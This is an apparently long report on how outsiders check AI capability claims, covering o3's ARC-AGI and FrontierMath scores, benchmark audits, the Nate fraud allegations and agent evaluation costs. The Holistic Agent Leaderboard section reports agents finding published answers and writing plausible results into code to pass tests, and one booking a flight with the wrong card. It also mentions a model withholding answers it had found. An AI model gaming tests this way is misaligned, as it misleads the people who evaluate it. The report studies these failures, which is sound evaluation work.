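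| Claim or score | What outsiders could see | Who checked, with cost or time | Finding | Direction of error | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions | The match and its rules | Players in a public Arena, four days | It won 99.4% of games, but one team beat it ten times in a row | None, unless read as "unbeatable" | OpenAI trained a stronger version |
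| AlphaStar beat StarCraft II professionals 10–0 | The match, later replays of ladder games | DeepMind on Blizzard's ladder, 30 games per race | Grandmaster level under tighter limits | Too high at first | DeepMind published the stricter result |
| KataGo is superhuman | The whole program | Wang and colleagues, 14% of KataGo's training compute | One adversary won 97.3% of games, and a person can copy its method | Too high for the worst case | Repairs helped, but new attacks worked |
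| Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots | A short video | Hu, $73.50 and under seven hours | First badge from screenshots, with remembered facts | None found | GPT-5.6 Sol finished it too |
| GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 | 25 of the 135 games | OpenAI, one rerun of those 25 games | Two memory settings raised its public score from 13.3% to 38.3% | Too low | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with its developer's memory features |
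| Devin completed real freelance jobs | Videos and a benchmark score | Answer.AI, 20 tasks in about a month | Three successes | Too high | Companies use Devin widely, but nobody seems to have repeated the test |
| Cursor's browser "kind of works" | The source code | A programmer, within two days | The published version didn't compile | Too high at first | Cursor repaired it, and it ran |
| Anthropic's compiler passed 99% of most test suites | The source code and a list of defects | Regehr, random test programs | It miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from one tool | Too high | After 11 fixes, no errors in about 400,000 tests |
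| The best model solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified | Tasks, tests and human fixes | OpenAI, at least six engineers for each of 138 tasks | 82 flawed tasks, while other audits found wrong fixes that passed | Both | OpenAI abandoned the benchmark |
| Sakana's agent made GPU code 10 to 100 times faster | The code | An X user, within days | Code listed as 150 times faster was three times slower | Too high | Sakana apologised and built a stricter benchmark |
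| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | A post on X | Thomas Bloom, without any new test | The solutions were already in print | Too high | AI systems have since proved many open conjectures |

Most of the errors made the system look better than it was. That doesn't tell us how often companies exaggerate, because people are more likely to check a claim that seems suspicious, and more likely to publicise a check that refutes it.

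### Two models called o3

To test a claim, an outsider needs the system it was about. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that it scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, notes that running the 400 public puzzles once at the cheaper setting cost $6,677. If the price rose in proportion to the computing, the same run at the expensive setting would have cost about $1.15 million.

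OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview, adapted for chat and other products, and that customers couldn't use as much computing as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on part of ARC-AGI-1, but hadn't trained the released model on it directly. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell from the scores how much each change mattered.

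The released model's best score is unknown. At high effort, o3 returned answers to 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first. The score on all 100 puzzles could be anywhere from about 30%, if every missing answer were wrong, to about 93%, if every one were right.

The same thing happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying in December that every available model scored below 2%, but that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* presents the gap as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks.

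OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched what Epoch AI later found. Chen had mentioned the aggressive settings too, so his statement was defensible, although a customer could easily have expected the released model to score 25%. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, replied that OpenAI had optimised the released model for cost, speed and real-world use. Epoch AI had also used a newer version of FrontierMath, so both the model and the test had changed.

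Models that customers can use have since scored higher than the preview. In November 2026, ARC Prize lists several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The preview's high scores correctly suggested what later models would achieve, but they were a poor guide to the product released under the same name.

### The company that owned the questions

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has access to all the problems, and to all the solutions except those for a holdout set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal it and asked before presenting the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI gave permission only shortly before it announced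 o3's score.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's representative mentioned the agreement and argued that AI companies themselves benefit from test sets their models haven't seen. A commenter replied that Epoch AI should get the agreement in writing, and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse.

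Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, but they can compare the problems it had solutions to with the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* does this for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Part of the benchmark | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

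The differences go in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. This is some evidence against large-scale memorisation. But with so few held-out problems, the ten-point difference in the first row has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the comparison can't rule out an advantage of 20 points. It also tests GPT-5.4 Pro, not o3, the model that prompted the concern.

### Right once or right every time

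Answer.AI's team complained that they couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete. A much simpler test shows that unpredictable mistakes are still a problem for the leading models of late 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

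The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four out of c. This is 1 for six correct answers and 5/15, or one third, for five. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, so a single mistake in 24 answers reduces it from 1 to one third.

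On this measure the top five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If their mistakes had been spread evenly at random, they would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 60% of the time. They did better because many mistakes fell on the same questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

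It is hard for a user to learn which questions to avoid. In most of the families where one of the leading models made any mistake, it had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Success on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed on a nearly identical one.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several leading models had already got wrong, so the 86% is not a success rate for easy questions in general. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less for an agent that works with text. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they didn't answer the variants or repeat the test, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%. Kelly and colleagues work at Google, but OpenAI's models took the first two places.

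### People doing the agent's work

A viewer may also be unable to tell whether an agent did the work at all. Cursor's chief executive said that its agents had run for a week without human intervention, but no one could confirm or refute this from the published code alone. The most serious accusation of hidden human work concerns Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the April 2025 indictment of Nate's founder, Albert Saniger.

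Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors the app worked "without human intervention" except in unusual cases, when its automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines allegedly entered the orders by hand, and Saniger raised more than $40 million partly because of his claims. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) announces a parallel civil case.

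A customer who ordered shoes through Nate's app would have received them whether software or a person had filled in the form. Investors could have placed test orders, but Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reports that the government alleges Nate gave their orders priority so that they would go smoothly. Anonymous orders, like the anonymous accounts DeepMind used for AlphaStar, would have prevented this special treatment, but they would not have shown whether software or a person was filling in the form. Nate's internal dashboard displayed the automation rate, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and called the figures a trade secret.

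These are only accusations. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger denied the charges in December 2025 and was free on a $250,000 bond. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends clients in such matters, said in June 2026 that both cases were in their early stages, with motions in the criminal case due in September and a conference on 5 November. The firm calls this the first AI-disclosure case to proceed toward trial instead of a settlement.

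### The price of a fair comparison

The Pokémon streams couldn't show whether Claude or Gemini was the better player, partly because nobody could afford to run both models many times in the same harness. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) attempted a fair comparison on a larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, testing nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Earlier researchers had rarely used one harness for several models, and had tested at least four of these nine in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks.

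The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of less than two dollars each. A funded research group can afford that, but some runs cost far more than others. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, because they estimated that this test alone would cost $20,000. Repeating the whole study ten times to measure the role of chance, as Bjarnason and colleagues did with SWE-bench, would cost about $400,000.

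The choice of harness greatly affected cost. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 cost $171 to run in a harness called SeeAct, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in one called Browser-Use, though their scores were only two percentage points apart. Claude models generally did better in Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. If a tester can afford only one harness, the choice may therefore determine which company's model scores higher.

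Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the records of some of the runs, and checked a sample of what it found by hand. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents had found the benchmark's published answers in eight cases. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. Some agents took actions that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. An agent that leaks a customer's card details gets the same zero as one that declines to answer, so the benchmark scores didn't show how serious a failure was.

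The records also showed that a harness that came with the customer service benchmark τ-bench mistakenly included real test tasks among its examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results. They found that some companies replace the model behind a name without notice, so repeating a test with identical settings may not test the same model.

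### Who grants access and who pays

Outside testers often depend on the companies they are testing. OpenAI supported three of the projects described here:

| Tester | What OpenAI provided | Terms and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Funding for FrontierMath and early access to GPT-5.4 | It may publish results for any model, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems |
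| ARC Prize | Early access to the o3 preview, and credits for testing the released o3 | Donors have no say in its tests |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Credits for testing OpenAI's models | They published the records of all runs, and their other funding came from foundations and Princeton University |

None of these terms gives OpenAI the right to edit the results. The trouble at Epoch AI came from a restriction on revealing who had paid. Free credits and early access can still influence testers who hope to receive them again, though the published results don't show obvious favouritism. ARC Prize, for example, used OpenAI's credits to test o3 and published much lower scores than those it had announced in December.

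Laws on AI do little to help outsiders check ordinary claims about ability. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to a model and test it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators were involved. Both laws are about dangers, and neither gives a customer or a researcher the right to rerun an advertised demonstration or test.

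US securities law covers exaggerated claims about what AI can do, but mainly those made to investors and clients. In 2024, two investment advisers paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI they didn't have, according to Quinn Emanuel. Such cases often come years after the claim and depend on investigators who can demand internal records.

### Tests that get too little out of a model

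A test can also understate what an agent can do, and the score alone won't show this. ARC Prize's harness deleted Sol's reasoning after every move. When an earlier model failed in similar ways, ARC Prize had attributed the failures to the model itself.

Faults in the setup are common. On three of the benchmarks whose records Kapoor and colleagues searched, agents ran into at least one fault, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of these agents would have failed anyway, so the faults don't account for the full 40%. Instructions can also lower a score. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but withheld an answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

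Testers also have to decide how much reasoning to allow. On Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at high effort, while Gemini 4 Neon's score hardly changed. But Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons, and o3 at high effort often returned no answer. A tester who wants a model's best performance therefore has to try several settings, which multiplies the cost.

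Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. The update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores for all models and left the rankings largely unchanged. The errors had therefore made models, possibly including o3 and GPT-5.4 Pro, look weaker at mathematics than they were.

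Which errors are found also depends on who is looking. OpenAI found the harmful settings in ARC-AGI-3, and an Anthropic researcher found the faults that had held Opus 4.5 to 42% on CORE-Bench. A developer whose model scores badly has a strong motive to examine the test, and has the engineers and computing to do it. A model without an interested developer, such as an old one or one from a small company, may keep an unfairly low score for a long time. Developers have much less reason to investigate a score that is too high, and in most of the cases where a claim was too high, an outsider discovered it. But OpenAI did report that its own model had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI corrected its own benchmark.

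### Results that are old when they appear

Careful tests take months, and companies release new models every few weeks. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions between May and July 2026 by looking for mistakes in the leading models of the time. Of the 18 models in the published results, 16 came out after the questions had been chosen. One of the models used to choose the questions was no longer available when the final tests began. The newer models already scored close to the maximum on a single try, so readers would have learned little about the best models without the benchmark's stricter measure.

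Results on ARC-AGI-3 changed even faster. In the Standard harness, ARC Prize lists Sol at 7.8% under 9 July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% under 2 September, eight weeks later. A researcher who spent that summer studying why models fail at these games would have published an explanation of a problem that newer models had largely overcome.

Many of the best independent studies tested older systems. The newest models in the comparison by Kapoor and colleagues were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down comes from early 2025, and the version of Devin that completed three of Answer.AI's 20 tasks is no longer sold. These results were informative when they appeared, but someone who quotes them today as evidence of what AI can't do is making an unsupported claim, as is a company that presents one good run as a general ability.

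Testing a new model immediately leaves less time to test it thoroughly. ARC Prize had time to test Claude Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort before the model's release, and it bases its official scores on single runs. Slower testing is more precise, but fewer people are still using the model by the time the results are ready.

Findings about a test stay useful longer than findings about a model. A grader that accepts an empty answer will accept one from next year's model too, until somebody fixes the grader. So the SWE-bench audits are still useful, even though the models they examined are out of date.

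### Products that anyone could inspect

The largest practical difference between the cases was whether outsiders could examine what the agent had made. Cursor, Sakana and Anthropic published the code their agents wrote, so outsiders could compile or time it within days. These tests didn't require the company's permission or access to the agent, and others could repeat them.

Most outsiders had little more than videos and a benchmark score to judge Devin by in the nine months before Cognition opened it to all paying customers. The o3 preview was even harder to check because OpenAI released a different model. Nate's customers could not tell from a completed purchase how it had been made.

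Even when an agent's product is public, it doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. For example, people can't tell from the code of Anthropic's compiler how many similar projects would fail.

Faults can also take a long time to find after publication. People could download and study KataGo from 2019, yet the ring attack seems to have gone unnoticed until 2022. The tasks and tests of SWE-bench Verified had been public for about a year and a half when OpenAI reported how many were flawed. The fault in Cursor's browser was easier to find because the compiler stopped with an error message, whereas researchers had to train an opponent against KataGo before they knew what to look for.
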